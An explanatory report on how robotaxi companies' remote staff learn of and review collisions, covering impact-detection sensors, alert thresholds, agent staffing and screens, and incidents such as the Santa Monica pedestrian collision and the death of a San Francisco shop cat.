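# How robotaxi companies' staff review collisions, and what they can see

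## Who watches a driverless taxi

A robotaxi is a taxi with no person at the wheel. The hardware and software in the car, called the automated driving system (ADS), do all the driving. A passenger books the taxi by phone, and it arrives empty. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest service in the United States. It operated in 14 cities by September 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *Waymo Expands Robotaxi Service To Denver, San Diego And Tampa* (2026). Tesla opened a service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 and has since added other cities. Amazon's Zoox and the Michigan company May Mobility run smaller fleets.

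The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, recorded about 120 crashes a month involving automated driving in early 2026, up from 85 a month the year before, according to Hindustan Times' *Waymo to roll out driverless vehicles in 4 new US cities*. That is about four a day across all companies. After an ordinary crash, the driver gets out, looks, and phones someone. A robotaxi has no driver and often no passenger, so remote staff have to find out that it crashed, judge how bad the crash was, send help and establish what happened. How they start depends on whether anyone was watching at the time, and as far as the companies have disclosed, usually nobody was.

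### What the car does alone

The ADS performs what is technically called the dynamic driving task. *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the California Department of Motor Vehicles' rules as revised in April 2026, defines this as everything needed in real time to operate a vehicle in traffic: steering, accelerating and braking, detecting and classifying objects, responding to them, planning manoeuvres, signalling and sounding the horn. The definition excludes choosing the destination and scheduling the trip.

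The task also has a fallback for when part of the system fails or the car leaves the conditions its makers designed it for. The ADS must then reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state that lowers the chance of a crash, often by pulling over to the roadside. No person needs to take part, which is the basis for every company's claim that its cars stay safe when they lose their connection to staff.

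Staff can still be involved in ways that are easily confused. A remote agent (job titles vary by company) answers requests from the car from a distant desk. In remote assistance, the agent gives the ADS information or advice while the ADS keeps control. The agent might confirm that a junction with dead traffic lights is clear, or suggest a path around a parked lorry. California's definition also lets the agent alert the ADS that it needs to fall back to a minimal risk condition. BSI (2023), the British standards body, calls remote assistance "event-driven" and says it excludes the driving task, the fallback and any immediate safety-critical intervention.

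Remote driving means steering, braking, accelerating or changing gear from a distance in real time. Under the California rules, anyone who does even part of the driving task this way is a remote driver.

Continuous monitoring is separate from remote assistance and remote driving. A person who monitors follows the live state of one or more cars throughout their trips to notice trouble that the cars have not reported. Assistance and driving differ in who controls the car, whereas monitoring concerns who starts the contact. A company could monitor every car without being able to drive any of them remotely, or it could keep remote driving for emergencies and not monitor its cars the rest of the time.

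### Who starts the contact

On 3 February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts sent seven companies a list of questions about their remote staff. Interiano (2026) answered for Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. The senator's office published that reply in one file with letters from Waymo, Zoox, Tesla, May Mobility, Motional and Nuro.

No remote agent at Waymo is watching a given car when it hits something, unless the car has a request open. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, wrote in the company's letter that remote agents are "not passively monitoring a vehicle or group of vehicles". The automated driving system (ADS) sends a request when it meets an ambiguous situation, sometimes even when it could confidently proceed. Software matches the request to a free agent with the right certification, who usually replies within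 seconds and then returns to a pool to wait for the next request, from any car. The ADS keeps driving in the meantime and can reject the advice. In the vast majority of cases, McNamara wrote, it has settled the question before the agent answers.

Zoox's account is less clear. Its general counsel, Christopher Nalevanko, wrote that remote staff monitor the robotaxis in the fleet, but also that these staff are not "in the loop" until the automated driving system sends them a request. Both statements can be true if monitoring means seeing where the cars are and whether they are moving, with live video only on request. Nalevanko did not say whether Zoox's monitoring works this way.

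Tesla's remote agents watch a queue of help requests from the ADS or riders. Internal software assigns them to cars, so they cannot connect to one at will. Once connected, they can do more than agents elsewhere. They can change the car's path, move it a short way forward or back, reboot its systems and, as a last resort, drive it. According to Tesla's letter, agents can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Another passage, however, allows direct input to start only when the car is stopped. Tesla says this lets agents move a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it.

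At May Mobility, agents approve or suggest driving choices that the car proposes, and the automated driving system may adjust, delay or refuse what they send. The agents have no access to steering, brakes or speed. Nicole DuPuis, who signed the company's letter, wrote of the rate at which the team "initiates sessions", which leaves it unclear whether an agent can check on a car without being asked.

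| Company | What remote agents follow between requests | Remote driving | Where they work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | No cars; they wait in a pool | No, apart from a 2 mph tool unused outside training | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines |
| Zoox | The fleet, in a form it has not described | No | Several US centres, which its letter does not name |
| Tesla | A queue of help requests | As a last resort, up to 10 mph | Austin, Texas, and Palo Alto, California |
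| May Mobility | Not stated | No | Ann Arbor, Michigan |

One Waymo tool comes close to remote driving. If a car stops in a lane of a fast road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is on the shoulder. Waymo does not count this as remote driving, and as of February 2026 it had never used the tool outside training.

Phil Koopman, a researcher on the safety of automated vehicles, thinks the industry draws the line between assisting and driving in its own favour. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he argues that a car asking for help may in effect drop for some tens of seconds from Level 4 of the industry's scale of automation, where the system drives with no human backup, to Level 2, where a human must supervise. The agent would then briefly be a driver, with a driver's responsibility. Under the California definition,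 the agent does not appear to be driving, because someone who approves a path does not steer or brake in real time.

Remote agents' advice can still do harm. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. The automated driving system could have rejected the advice but did not. A company reviewing a collision may therefore have to investigate its own staff's actions. Aurora requires its safety organisation to analyse any crash that happens while a remote session is active.

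### Who does what at Waymo

Waymo has disclosed more than the others about how it divides the work. General remote agents in the United States and the Philippines handle everyday requests, which range from checking whether a car is occupied or clean to harder tasks such as suggesting a path around an obstacle. Agents can use only the tools they are certified to use. Outside vendors help run the overseas teams under Waymo's supervision.

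The event response team handles collisions. Its members are the most senior agents, and all of them work in the United States. They also deal with police, riders and tow trucks. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes how a police officer in Austin had to move a Waymo car after a shooting. The officer, who was in communication with Waymo, took nearly a minute to disengage the automated driving system and drive the car into a garage. Waymo said the whole episode lasted less than three minutes.

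A third group, the rider support team, speaks to passengers and contacts them when the software detects an interrupted trip. In a January filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) also describes incident managers on duty around the clock, who coordinate the company's response to a crisis and can call on more than 100 specialists.

None of these people can push a car out of the road. Waymo has a roadside assistance team for that, but crews take time to arrive, and police officers and firefighters are often there first. TechCrunch's *Waymo relies on firefighters and police to bail out stuck robotaxis* identified at least six emergencies in which first responders took control of Waymo cars and moved them out of traffic. At a hearing reported by the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, city officials and Waymo agreed that the company relies too much on first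 responders. A California law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 will require companies to provide "local incident technicians" on site, but Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) gives its effective date as July 2028.

### Seventy agents, three thousand cars

Waymo told the senator that about 70 remote agents are on duty worldwide at any time and that its fleet has more than 3,000 vehicles. That is roughly 43 vehicles per agent. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) adds that the 70 include the event response team.

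This is a rough ceiling, because the 3,000 include cars that are charging, being washed or parked. Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026), an analysis for California legislators, notes that the number operating at any one time is unclear. It can be estimated from mileage. Waymo's cars cover more than 4 million miles a week, or about 23,800 miles in an average hour. If a car in service averages 15 to 20 mph with stops included (an assumption, not a Waymo figure), about 1,200 to 1,600 cars are driving at an average moment, or 17 to 23 per agent. The number per agent would be higher on a busy evening, or if event response agents do not take ordinary requests and are left out of the count.

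Either figure is too high for anyone to be watching the cars. The same analysis cites a study by Bogg and Birrell of how many automated vehicles one person can supervise by observation alone. Performance peaked at five vehicles and held up during brief surges to nine. Above that, supervisors began to miss moments when they should have intervened. With only three vehicles, they intervened unnecessarily and mistook normal driving for a fault. The bill under analysis would have required at least one remote agent for every five passenger vehicles, and at that ratio Waymo's 70 agents could cover 350 vehicles. Legal 500's list of the signed law's main provisions doesn't include a ratio.

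Waymo's agents do not supervise the cars, however, so the number of cars matters less than the number of requests and the time each one takes. If each request took 30 seconds, 70 agents could answer 8,400 an hour, or six from each of 1,400 moving cars. Waymo and the other six companies treat the actual frequency of requests as confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how close Waymo's agents are to their limit on an ordinary day.

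On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and the pool of agents could not keep up with requests from Waymo's cars. Cars that would normally treat a dark signal as a four-way stop sent requests to confirm that it was safe to go. From about 5 pm there were far more requests than usual, replies slowed, and some cars sat waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Not all of these stops involved dark signals, and over 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself, so at most 63 ended with someone retrieving the car. City dispatchers called Waymo 31 times that day and spent 53 minutes on hold on one call, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. Since 1 July 2026 California has required companies to answer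 such calls within 30 seconds.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden jumps in requests about dead signals, and a way to mark a blacked-out area so that cars there send fewer requests. These measures deal with power cuts, but an earthquake could increase requests and collisions at the same time, and the same 70 people would have to handle both.

The company has not disclosed how many of the 70 belong to the event response team. About half of the 70 work in the United States, where the whole team is based, so the team can have no more than about 35 people on duty. The number may be far smaller.

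The fleet has grown since February, passing 4,000 cars by September. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) relays a report by the news site Semafor that Waymo wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later. Waymo's staffing figure has not been publicly updated, and the Assembly committee was still using 70 agents on duty in June. If that number has not changed, there are now about 57 cars per agent. At February's ratio, 20,000 cars would require about 470 agents on duty at once. Waymo expects to need fewer, because its cars send fewer requests per mile as the software improves.

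### Training, shifts and licences

Waymo trains its agents with lectures, shadowing and simulations that replay real events, and tests them separately on each type of request. It withdraws certification immediately after a mistake and retrains everyone every six months. Typical shifts last nine hours, including one from 9 pm to 6 am. Tesla's agents spend about 7.5 hours a shift at the desk and work at most five days in a row, while May Mobility's take ten minutes off for every 75 worked. Zoox requires regular breaks but gave no hours. All four companies require a driving licence and check driving records. Waymo's agents in the Philippines hold Philippine licences, and the office of Senator Edward J. Markey objects that a foreign licence doesn't prove that someone knows American road rules. Waymo replies that it trains them on local rules, and the Assembly committee's analysts saw no need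 for a US licence in a job that involves no driving. The new California law may not settle the matter, since *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Advances*, from Senator Dave Cortese's office, describes its location and licence rules as applying to remote drivers, and Waymo says it has no remote drivers. The state's April 2026 regulations do set licensing and training standards for remote assistants as well, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. In 2025 an outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, checked Waymo against industry guidance, SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Use Case* (2023). SAE published a companion document on training, *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors*, in August 2026.

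### From impact to report

Any contact between the car and a person, animal, vehicle or object is an impact event, whether or not the car detects it. If the ADS infers that one has occurred, it sends staff an impact alert. A remote agent then connects and tries to work out what the car touched and whether anyone is hurt, perhaps while the car is already pulling over. Next, staff assign a severity grade, which determines whom the company calls and how fast, and contact the rider, the emergency services and a field crew. They later get fuller evidence from the data offload, the transfer of recorded video and sensor logs from the car to the company. Staff use this to reconstruct the collision, and the company reports it to state regulators and to NHTSA, whose Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving. Because nobody is watching the car, this process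 normally starts only after an alert. If the ADS misses the contact, staff may hear of it only when a rider, a police officer or the person the car hit gets in touch.

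## How the car detects an impact and alerts staff

A crash hard enough to fire the airbags is easy to detect. Accelerometers, sensors that measure how sharply a car speeds up or slows down, have triggered airbags for decades. Carmakers set them to ignore small knocks, such as a shopping trolley rolling into a door. A human driver notices small knocks by hearing a bump or seeing someone fall, but a robotaxi's ADS has to infer them from its sensors. If the ADS misses an impact, it sends no alert, and staff probably won't review the collision.

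Companies have published little about how the cars now on the road detect an impact and alert staff. Their patents give more detail, but the cars may not work the way the patents describe.

### From a jolt to a collision

The simplest method compares how the car moved with how it was expected to move. *Method and System for Detecting Vehicle Collisions* (2024), a Waymo European patent that began as a US application in 2016, describes a computer that subtracts the car's expected acceleration over a short period from the acceleration its sensors measured. If the difference is above a threshold, the computer registers an occurrence and assigns it to a collision category, which determines how the car responds.

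The subtraction matters because cars brake and turn hard in ordinary driving. Suppose the ADS brakes at 0.6 g, or six-tenths of the acceleration due to gravity. If the accelerometer also reads 0.6 g, braking accounts for the whole reading. If it jumps to 0.9 g for an instant, something else caused the other 0.3 g, perhaps an impact from another car. Wheel-speed sensors can also help check this, since a car that isn't skidding should slow at the same rate as its wheels.

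Potholes also cause jolts that the ADS did not command. In Dallas in November 2025, a Waymo car's left wheels dropped into one at 9 mph and its underside struck the road, according to a crash report published by NHTSA (2025). *Low-Impact Collision Detection* (Albinsson, Angelis and Yang, 2021), a Volvo patent application, proposes comparing the acceleration with readings from level sensors, which measure the height of the body above the wheels. Presumably this would help tell potholes from collisions because a pothole moves a wheel relative to the body, whereas a knock on the bumper pushes the body without moving the suspension much.

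Unlike older cars, a robotaxi has cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) that track the people and vehicles around it, and this data can also help detect a collision. *Low Impact Detection for Automated Driving Vehicles* (Kanzler, 2022) describes using these driving sensors to identify a possible low-speed collision and the car's crash sensors to determine whether it happened. A faint jolt at the front left corner is stronger evidence of a collision if the driving sensors have just tracked a cyclist to that corner than if the road was empty.

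Zoox has patented a system that identifies low-energy impacts with two kinds of sensor. GreyB's *Zoox Robotaxi Patents* lists it among the company's main technologies. Strips of resistive film on the lower body change their conductivity when a blow bends them, and microphones around the car pick up the sound. Software then estimates where the blow landed, for example by separating the sensors with strong signals from those with weak ones and taking the centre of the strong group. If the film signals indicate a blow to the front left corner, the microphones there should also have picked up a sound, and the tracking software should have detected an object nearby. If these sources don't agree, the software can dismiss the signal as a slammed door or a horn. *Distributed Vehicle Body Sensors for Event Detection* (2022) also divides the body into regions with their own sensors, and links a region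 to a type of event.

After the software infers a contact, it must classify which part of the car was involved, how much force there was, and what kind of object it touched. Misclassifying a contact can do more harm than missing it, as when a Cruise car misclassified its impact with a pedestrian in October 2023 and pulled over with her underneath.

### Why soft contact is hard to detect

On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. She had come out from behind a tall SUV, and the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her, according to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026). If the car weighed 2,200 kg and the child 30 kg, and they briefly moved together on contact, the collision would have slowed the car by about 0.08 mph. Hard braking at 0.7 g slows a car by that much in about five milliseconds,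 so an accelerometer already recording an emergency stop would have shown little sign of the impact.

Waymo says the ADS detected her as soon as she began to emerge, so it had better evidence in this case. Acceleration alone is a poor guide to what happened to a person. Zoox's patent gives 5,000 joules as an example threshold between high-energy and low-energy impacts. On the same assumptions about the car, hitting a 75 kg adult at 20 mph involves about 2,900 joules, which would count as low-energy even though it could injure the person badly.

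Slow contact is even harder to detect. A gentle push spreads its force over a longer time, so the peak is lower and may not stand out from the vibration of normal driving. If the car is just setting off, its acceleration is already changing, which can also mask the contact.

The other sensors can also miss contact under the car. The car's body hides the ground beneath it from cameras and lidar on the roof and sides. Something already lying under the car does not touch the bumper, and when a tyre rolls over it, the car rises and falls much as it would over rubbish or a broken road surface.

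### The cat on 16th Street

Shortly before midnight on 27 October 2025, a Waymo car stopped outside Randa's Market on 16th Street in San Francisco to pick up passengers. The shop's cat, KitKat, sat down in the road, partly under the car's front right corner. Waymo's report to NHTSA (2025) describes a pedestrian who crouched and appeared to reach for the cat, which moved further under the car. After the pedestrian stepped back onto the pavement, the car left at about 5 mph, and its rear right tyre hit the cat, which died.

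In its first public statement, Waymo instead said the cat had "darted under our vehicle as it was pulling away". Mission Local (2025) later obtained video from the shop's cameras, which shows the cat under the car for about 25 seconds before the car moved off. Waymo explained that it had not mentioned the woman who tried to help because it did not want her to feel blamed, but this does not explain why it said the cat had "darted".

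According to a news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, a Waymo spokeswoman said that staff had viewed the car's footage shortly after the cat's death, and her description of it matched the shop's video. So the cameras recorded at least some of what happened before the car left, but that doesn't show that the ADS was still tracking the cat when the car pulled away. The federal report was written afterwards, and neither it nor Waymo's statements to the press cover what the software detected at the time.

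Missy Cummings, who heads the Autonomy and Robotics Center at George Mason University, told Mission Local that Waymo's cars lack "object permanence", the understanding that something still exists when it is out of sight, and that they immediately lose track of anything that goes underneath them. Her claim may be too broad, because tracking software can keep estimating where an object is after its sensors stop detecting it, but it fits what this car did. A person had been crouching at the car's front corner seconds earlier, which would have made many human drivers get out and look.

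Waymo has not made clear whether the ADS detected the contact at the time, and the evidence suggests it did not. The company designs its cars to pull over when they detect a collision. One witness, a driver on 16th Street, told Mission Local that the car swerved in front of him just after running over the cat, going faster than a person would on such a busy street. The federal report does not mention a pullover or a call to the passengers, and it says that Waymo "later received notice" of the death.

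Several people could have given that notice. The day after the collision, someone complained to 311, the city's line for non-emergency problems, according to The Star's *San Francisco mourns cat killed by Waymo self-driving car* (2025). Neighbours blamed a Waymo from the start, but the company did not acknowledge the collision until Thursday, three days after it happened, according to Mission Local's *Waymo confirms its car killed KitKat, Mission bodega cat* (2025). Waymo may have known about the collision well before then.

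The woman in the video thinks Waymo should put sensors under its cars and give people outside a way to communicate with the cars. Either might have kept the car from leaving, and the sensors could also have registered the contact afterwards.

### How many alerts are real

A company could catch more light impacts by lowering the threshold at which the software registers an impact. Potholes and slammed doors would then cause more false alerts, which could easily outnumber the real ones because real impacts are rare.

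Waymo's cars drive about 4 million miles a week. In a hypothetical week with made-up figures, the cars have 100 real impacts over that distance, and the software detects 99 per cent of them but also sends one false alert for every 1,000 miles. Staff would receive 99 real alerts and 4,000 false ones, so about 2.4 per cent of the alerts would be real.

The assumed 100 impacts a week may well be too high, because NHTSA counts about 120 crashes a month across all companies, though companies do not have to report every light contact. If there were 25 impacts a week, only 0.6 per cent of the alerts would be for real impacts.

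Raising the threshold removes false alerts and loses some real ones:

| Setting (all rates assumed) | False alerts a week | Real impacts missed, out of 100 | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold: detects 99%, one false alert per 1,000 miles | 4,000 | 1 | 2.4% |
| Higher threshold: detects 90%, one per 10,000 miles | 400 | 10 | 18% |
| Highest threshold: detects 70%, one per 100,000 miles | 40 | 30 | 64% |
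| Low threshold, but a second sensor must agree | 200 | 6 | 32% |

At the highest threshold, most alerts are worth an agent's time, but the car misses 30 impacts a week. These would mostly be the softest impacts, which can still be serious for a person the car hits, as the figures for the child in Santa Monica show.

The last row shows the results if the second sensor confirms 95 per cent of the real impacts and 5 per cent of the false ones. On every measure, adding this sensor works better than raising the threshold, which helps explain why the patents combine sensors. But the result depends on the two sensors making different mistakes. A pothole jolts the car and makes a noise, so an accelerometer and a microphone could easily both mistake it for a collision.

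Staff could probably cope with the number of alerts even at the low threshold. About 4,100 a week is 24 an hour, and if each took a minute to dismiss, that would take less than half of one person's time. The bigger risk is that someone who has dismissed forty alerts in a row will dismiss the next one without looking properly.

False alerts would also disrupt the service if the car pulled over after each one. Waymo provides more than 400,000 paid trips a week, so 4,000 needless stops a week would interrupt about one trip in a hundred. A company could reduce these disruptions by setting a low threshold for alerting staff and a higher one for pulling over. But the car would then keep driving after a possible impact until someone had checked it, which would be bad if the impact was real.

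### A hundred milliseconds

When a Waymo car detects a collision, it sends an alert asking staff to confirm the collision. Waymo designed these alerts to reach staff in about 100 milliseconds, according to Ryan McNamara's letter to Senator Markey. McNamara also gave the median one-way latency between cars and remote agents as 150 milliseconds for the US centres and 250 for those abroad.

Waymo's event response team is in the United States, so the relevant comparison is the median of 150 milliseconds. An alert that arrives in 100 milliseconds would have to be faster than the typical message on the same route. It could be, because an alert is a small message and the median may include video, which takes longer to prepare and send. The 100 milliseconds may also be a target, while the 150 is a measurement. McNamara did not explain the difference, and he defined latency as the time to transmit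 "a piece of information", which would seem to cover an alert. May Mobility gives 100 to 140 milliseconds between its vehicles and its centre in Michigan, so Waymo's figure is plausible for a good connection.

The missing 50 milliseconds make little practical difference. A car moving at 17 mph travels about 2.5 feet in 100 milliseconds and 3.7 feet in 150. The agent then has to notice the alert, look at any video that comes with it and decide what happened, which takes seconds at best.

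The figure also doesn't include the time the ADS needs to infer that there was an impact. The message could be delayed too, if the crash damages the car's antenna or happens where the signal is poor, and the figure doesn't account for that. In Waymo's letter, McNamara wrote that agents must escalate when they experience significant delays, and that the ADS looks for a safe place to pull over if it cannot keep a stable connection.

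Waymo designed the ADS to pull over after detecting a collision "with or without this confirmation" from the agent. If the car begins to pull over within a second or two, it may be well into the maneuver before the agent has understood the scene.

### Staying still or pulling over

A car that stops in its lane after a collision can be hit again. In Waymo's first Denver crash, in late August 2026, the robotaxi was stopped for a pedestrian when one car hit another and pushed it into the back of the Waymo, according to Denver7, a local television station. A stopped robotaxi may have passengers inside, and it may block an ambulance. If it has to wait for permission to move, it depends on a working connection and a free agent. Zoox emphasizes that its ADS can pull over automatically without any contact with staff.

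Pulling over is safe only if nobody is under the car or caught against it. As the cat's death shows, a robotaxi's sensors are weakest in those places, and the software that checks whether the way is clear may be the same software that just failed to avoid a collision. A mistake can turn a minor injury into a fatal one, because a five-second pullover at 5 mph could drag a trapped person about 37 feet.

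Whether a robotaxi should move after a collision depends on how likely it is that someone is underneath and how likely a second collision is if the car stays put. If dragging someone is 100 times as harmful as being hit from behind while stopped (an assumed figure), moving is better only when the chance that someone is underneath is less than a hundredth of the chance of a second collision. That is probably the case on a motorway at night after another car has clipped the robotaxi's rear corner, but almost certainly not on a city street after contact with a pedestrian.

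A car can also hurt someone by staying still. In Scottsdale, Arizona, in November 2025, two passengers took off their seatbelts and opened a rear door while their Waymo was moving. The ADS detected the open door and began to slow. One passenger stepped out, and the rear right tyre stopped on that person's foot. The car stayed there until emergency services arrived and lifted its right side, as Waymo reported to NHTSA (2025). The passenger went to hospital with moderate injuries. Rolling forward a few inches would have freed the foot sooner, perhaps with further injury. A human driver could have asked the passenger before deciding whether to move. Waymo's report does not mention whether a remote agent considered moving the car.

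In March, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its preliminary findings on the Santa Monica collision. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car had no one inside and stopped in its lane almost immediately after hitting the girl. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. A remote agent in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later gave the car directions to move to the side of the road, where it stayed until the police came.

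This does not quite match the description McNamara sent to the senator 25 days after the crash, because a car that pulls over with or without confirmation should not have needed directions to the kerb. The ADS may respond differently when it has hit a pedestrian, which would fit a design like the one in Waymo's patent, where the collision category determines the response. Or it may not have found a suitable place to pull over by itself. Waymo wrote in a 2024 help page for riders that the car will pull over or, if it determines that this is safest, stop in the road, so its response can vary.

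Staying stopped in the lane, as the car did in Santa Monica, looks like the better default on slow streets. Waiting a minute or two outside a school poses little danger and gives the agent time to find out where the injured person is. Waiting in a lane on a fast road is much more dangerous, so an automatic pullover is easier to justify there. Neither rule works well when the ADS has misidentified what the car hit.

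### When people report it first

If the car detects an impact, Waymo's support team calls the riders through the car's speakers or by phone. Riders can also call support themselves from the passenger screen or the app. The Independent reported that a passenger whose Waymo hit a dog in San Francisco in November 2025 wrote online about trying to reach customer support and calling the police while a crowd gathered. Waymo later phoned to ask whether the riders were all right. It is unclear from the published account whether an alert from the car or the passenger's own call prompted Waymo to phone. Waymo's federal report on what was apparently the same collision, published by NHTSA (2025), lists the speed as 20 mph but not how staff found out.

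People outside the car have fewer options than riders. Waymo puts a QR code on its cars' front doors that links to a collision form and an insurance card. Police officers can reach a support team at any hour through the screens inside the car. Denver's police advise anyone who sees a crash involving a Waymo to call them and wait at the scene for an officer.

These routes work best when the car is still there. A pedestrian cannot scan the code on a car that has driven off, and someone who is badly hurt is unlikely to fill in a form. A witness who reports a collision later may know only the street and the approximate time, so staff must work out which of the company's cars was involved.

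Several of Waymo's reports to regulators began with an allegation. In November 2024, the company received an allegation that one of its cars might have hit a pedestrian in Los Angeles at 4:04 am. The pedestrian had crossed in front of the car, then turned back and approached it as it slowed, and later claimed a minor injury. Waymo reported the incident as a crash, although according to its report to NHTSA (2024), the car was not damaged and it was "not clear" that any contact had occurred.

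Even with a test driver in the car, the company may still be unsure whether a collision happened. In July 2024 a cyclist put out a hand and touched a stationary Waymo, backed up slightly, dropped the bicycle and fell. Although a test driver was on board, the company again considered it unclear whether the car and the bicycle had collided. Waymo (2024) gave a media allegation of a crash as one reason for filing its report with California's Department of Motor Vehicles.

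In other cases the alleged collision was between other vehicles, so the car may have had no jolt to detect. On 28 May 2024 Waymo received an allegation that one of its cars had contributed to a low-speed collision between a fire engine and an SUV in San Francisco, according to NHTSA (2024). On 3 November 2025 it learned of another car's alleged part in a crash between two SUVs, according to NHTSA (2025). To detect such cases, the ADS would have to recognise that its own driving had contributed to a collision between other vehicles, which better impact sensors would not help it do.

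Reports like these cannot show how often the cars miss a contact, since they include only cases that someone complained about. A company could estimate the rate by searching its recordings for people or animals whose recorded paths touched the car's outline without triggering an alert, though this would miss anything the sensors never picked up. None of the seven companies gave such an estimate in its letter to Senator Markey.

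## What a remote agent sees in the first minute

The remote agent who receives an impact alert has usually not been watching the car. By the time the agent's screen opens, the collision is over and the car may already be pulling over. The agent must work out from the screen what the car hit and whether anyone is hurt. Companies have mostly described what the screen shows during routine requests, such as when cones block a lane, and have published very little about what it shows after a collision.

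### Video and a drawing

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), named after the company's term for remote assistance at the time, gives the most detailed account of what its agents see on screen. They see live video from the car's exterior cameras, which they can rewind, and a 3D drawing of what the car detects around it. The car usually sends a question, such as which lane a row of cones closes. The agent can answer it, ask the car to use a particular lane or propose a path.

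The drawing contains only what the ADS has detected, labelled as the ADS has classified it. If the ADS mistakes a person lying in the road for debris, the drawing will show debris, though the person may be easy to recognise on video. An agent reviewing a collision should look at the video before trusting the drawing. The drawing is still useful because a mismatch with the video means the software has probably misclassified something and should not be moving the car.

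Waymo has added little to this description since 2024. In a February 2026 letter, Ryan McNamara referred Senator Markey to the same explainer and its videos, so the basic layout has probably not changed much. The update Waymo published that month covers staffing and connection speed instead, and the company treats its operating procedures as confidential.

Zoox calls its remote assistance TeleGuidance. Its agents can see and hear what the ADS does, and can also see the actions it intends to take, Christopher Nalevanko wrote in the company's letter. In a routine request, a short message appears in a small coloured window at the side of the screen, and the agent draws a new route around an obstacle with a mouse, according to a 2024 New York Times article quoted in NextDraft's *Me and My RC*.

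The intended path could be the most useful item on the screen just after a collision, because if the car is about to pull over, the agent can see where it will go and check the video for anyone in the way. Motional and May Mobility also send their agents a plan to approve or change. But in these descriptions, the car waits for an answer, whereas Waymo and Zoox designed their cars to be able to pull over without one.

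### Sound and the cabin

Companies differ more in what they let agents hear, and in whether agents can see inside the car.

| Company | Outside the car | Sound | Inside the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Live video with rewind, and a drawing of detected objects | Not stated for agents; support staff can call riders | Agents check whether a car is occupied or clean; method not stated |
| Zoox | What the ADS sees and intends to do | What the ADS hears | Not stated |
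| Motional | Exterior cameras and sensors | No cabin audio | No view |
| Tesla | Video; views not stated | Two-way audio with riders who ask for help | Not stated |

Motional's restriction protects passengers' privacy, but it also means that an agent looking at a collision can't see whether a passenger has hit their head and has to rely on someone else to ask. A rider is often the best witness, since they felt the impact and may have seen what caused it. Tesla's agents can talk to riders directly, but in the company's letter Karen Steakley described this only for riders who request help, which an unconscious rider can't do.

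Sound from outside the car can also alert an agent to someone underneath who is out of sight but able to shout, and bystanders often shout at a car that is about to move. Nalevanko mentioned an agent's "visual or audio information", so some sound reaches Zoox's agents. He did not specify whether it comes from outside the car, though microphones used by the ADS probably pick up outside sound because it needs to detect sirens.

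### What companies have disclosed about collisions

McNamara wrote that Waymo's event response team documents the scene of a collision with photos, police reports and sensor logs. Much of that evidence arrives well after the first minute. He did not describe what appears on the screen with the alert, such as a clip of the impact or a mark showing where the car was hit.

In a thesis on workplaces for remote operators of automated vehicles, Graf developed software to help an operator quickly understand what had triggered a takeover request, and a camera control for surveying the surroundings. After a collision, similar software would save time by opening the video at the moment of impact, from the camera nearest the point of contact. A car with sensors in each body panel, like the one in Zoox's patent, would have the data needed to do this.

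The Santa Monica collision of January 2026 is the best-documented case of a Waymo agent responding to an injury. NTSB investigators found that a girl had got out of a car queuing outside her school just before she ran into the road. The Waymo hit her near its front right headlight, and she then walked to the kerb.

An agent who joined ten seconds later might have seen only a stopped car, an empty lane and some children on the pavement, with nothing to show which child was injured. The agent did call 911, so they must have learned of the injury somehow, perhaps from rewound video or the alert itself. The NTSB has not yet published what was on the agent's screen.

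### The seconds before the agent joined

Rewinding solves part of this problem, but it takes time. Suppose an agent opens the video four seconds after an impact, then rewinds and watches eight seconds of recording. The agent now knows how the collision happened, but 12 seconds have passed since the impact. A car that began a five-second pullover one second after the impact would have finished it six seconds before that.

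Replaying video therefore helps an agent decide whom to call more than it helps them stop the car from pulling over when that would cause harm. To stop the car, the agent would have to watch the live view first and guess what caused the impact. One person could watch live while another replays the impact, but no company has described working this way.

The amount of video available also matters. Waymo has not disclosed how far back its agents can replay video, or whether they can replay it from every camera. A clip that ends too early can be worse than none, because the agent may not realise that the important part came after it. Following the October 2023 crash, Cruise's staff first received a three-second clip that ended too early.

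### Under and beside the car

Some things do not appear on the screen because no camera can see them. In a made-up example, a camera sits on the roof, 6 feet above the road, and the front edge of the bonnet is 6 feet ahead of it and 3 feet high. The camera's lowest line of sight past the bonnet meets the road 12 feet ahead of the camera, so the bonnet hides the first 6 feet of road in front of the car.

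A 4-foot-tall child standing against the bumper would be visible from the chest up. If the car knocked the child down and they lay flat, rising about a foot above the road, this camera would not show them at all anywhere within 4 feet of the bumper.

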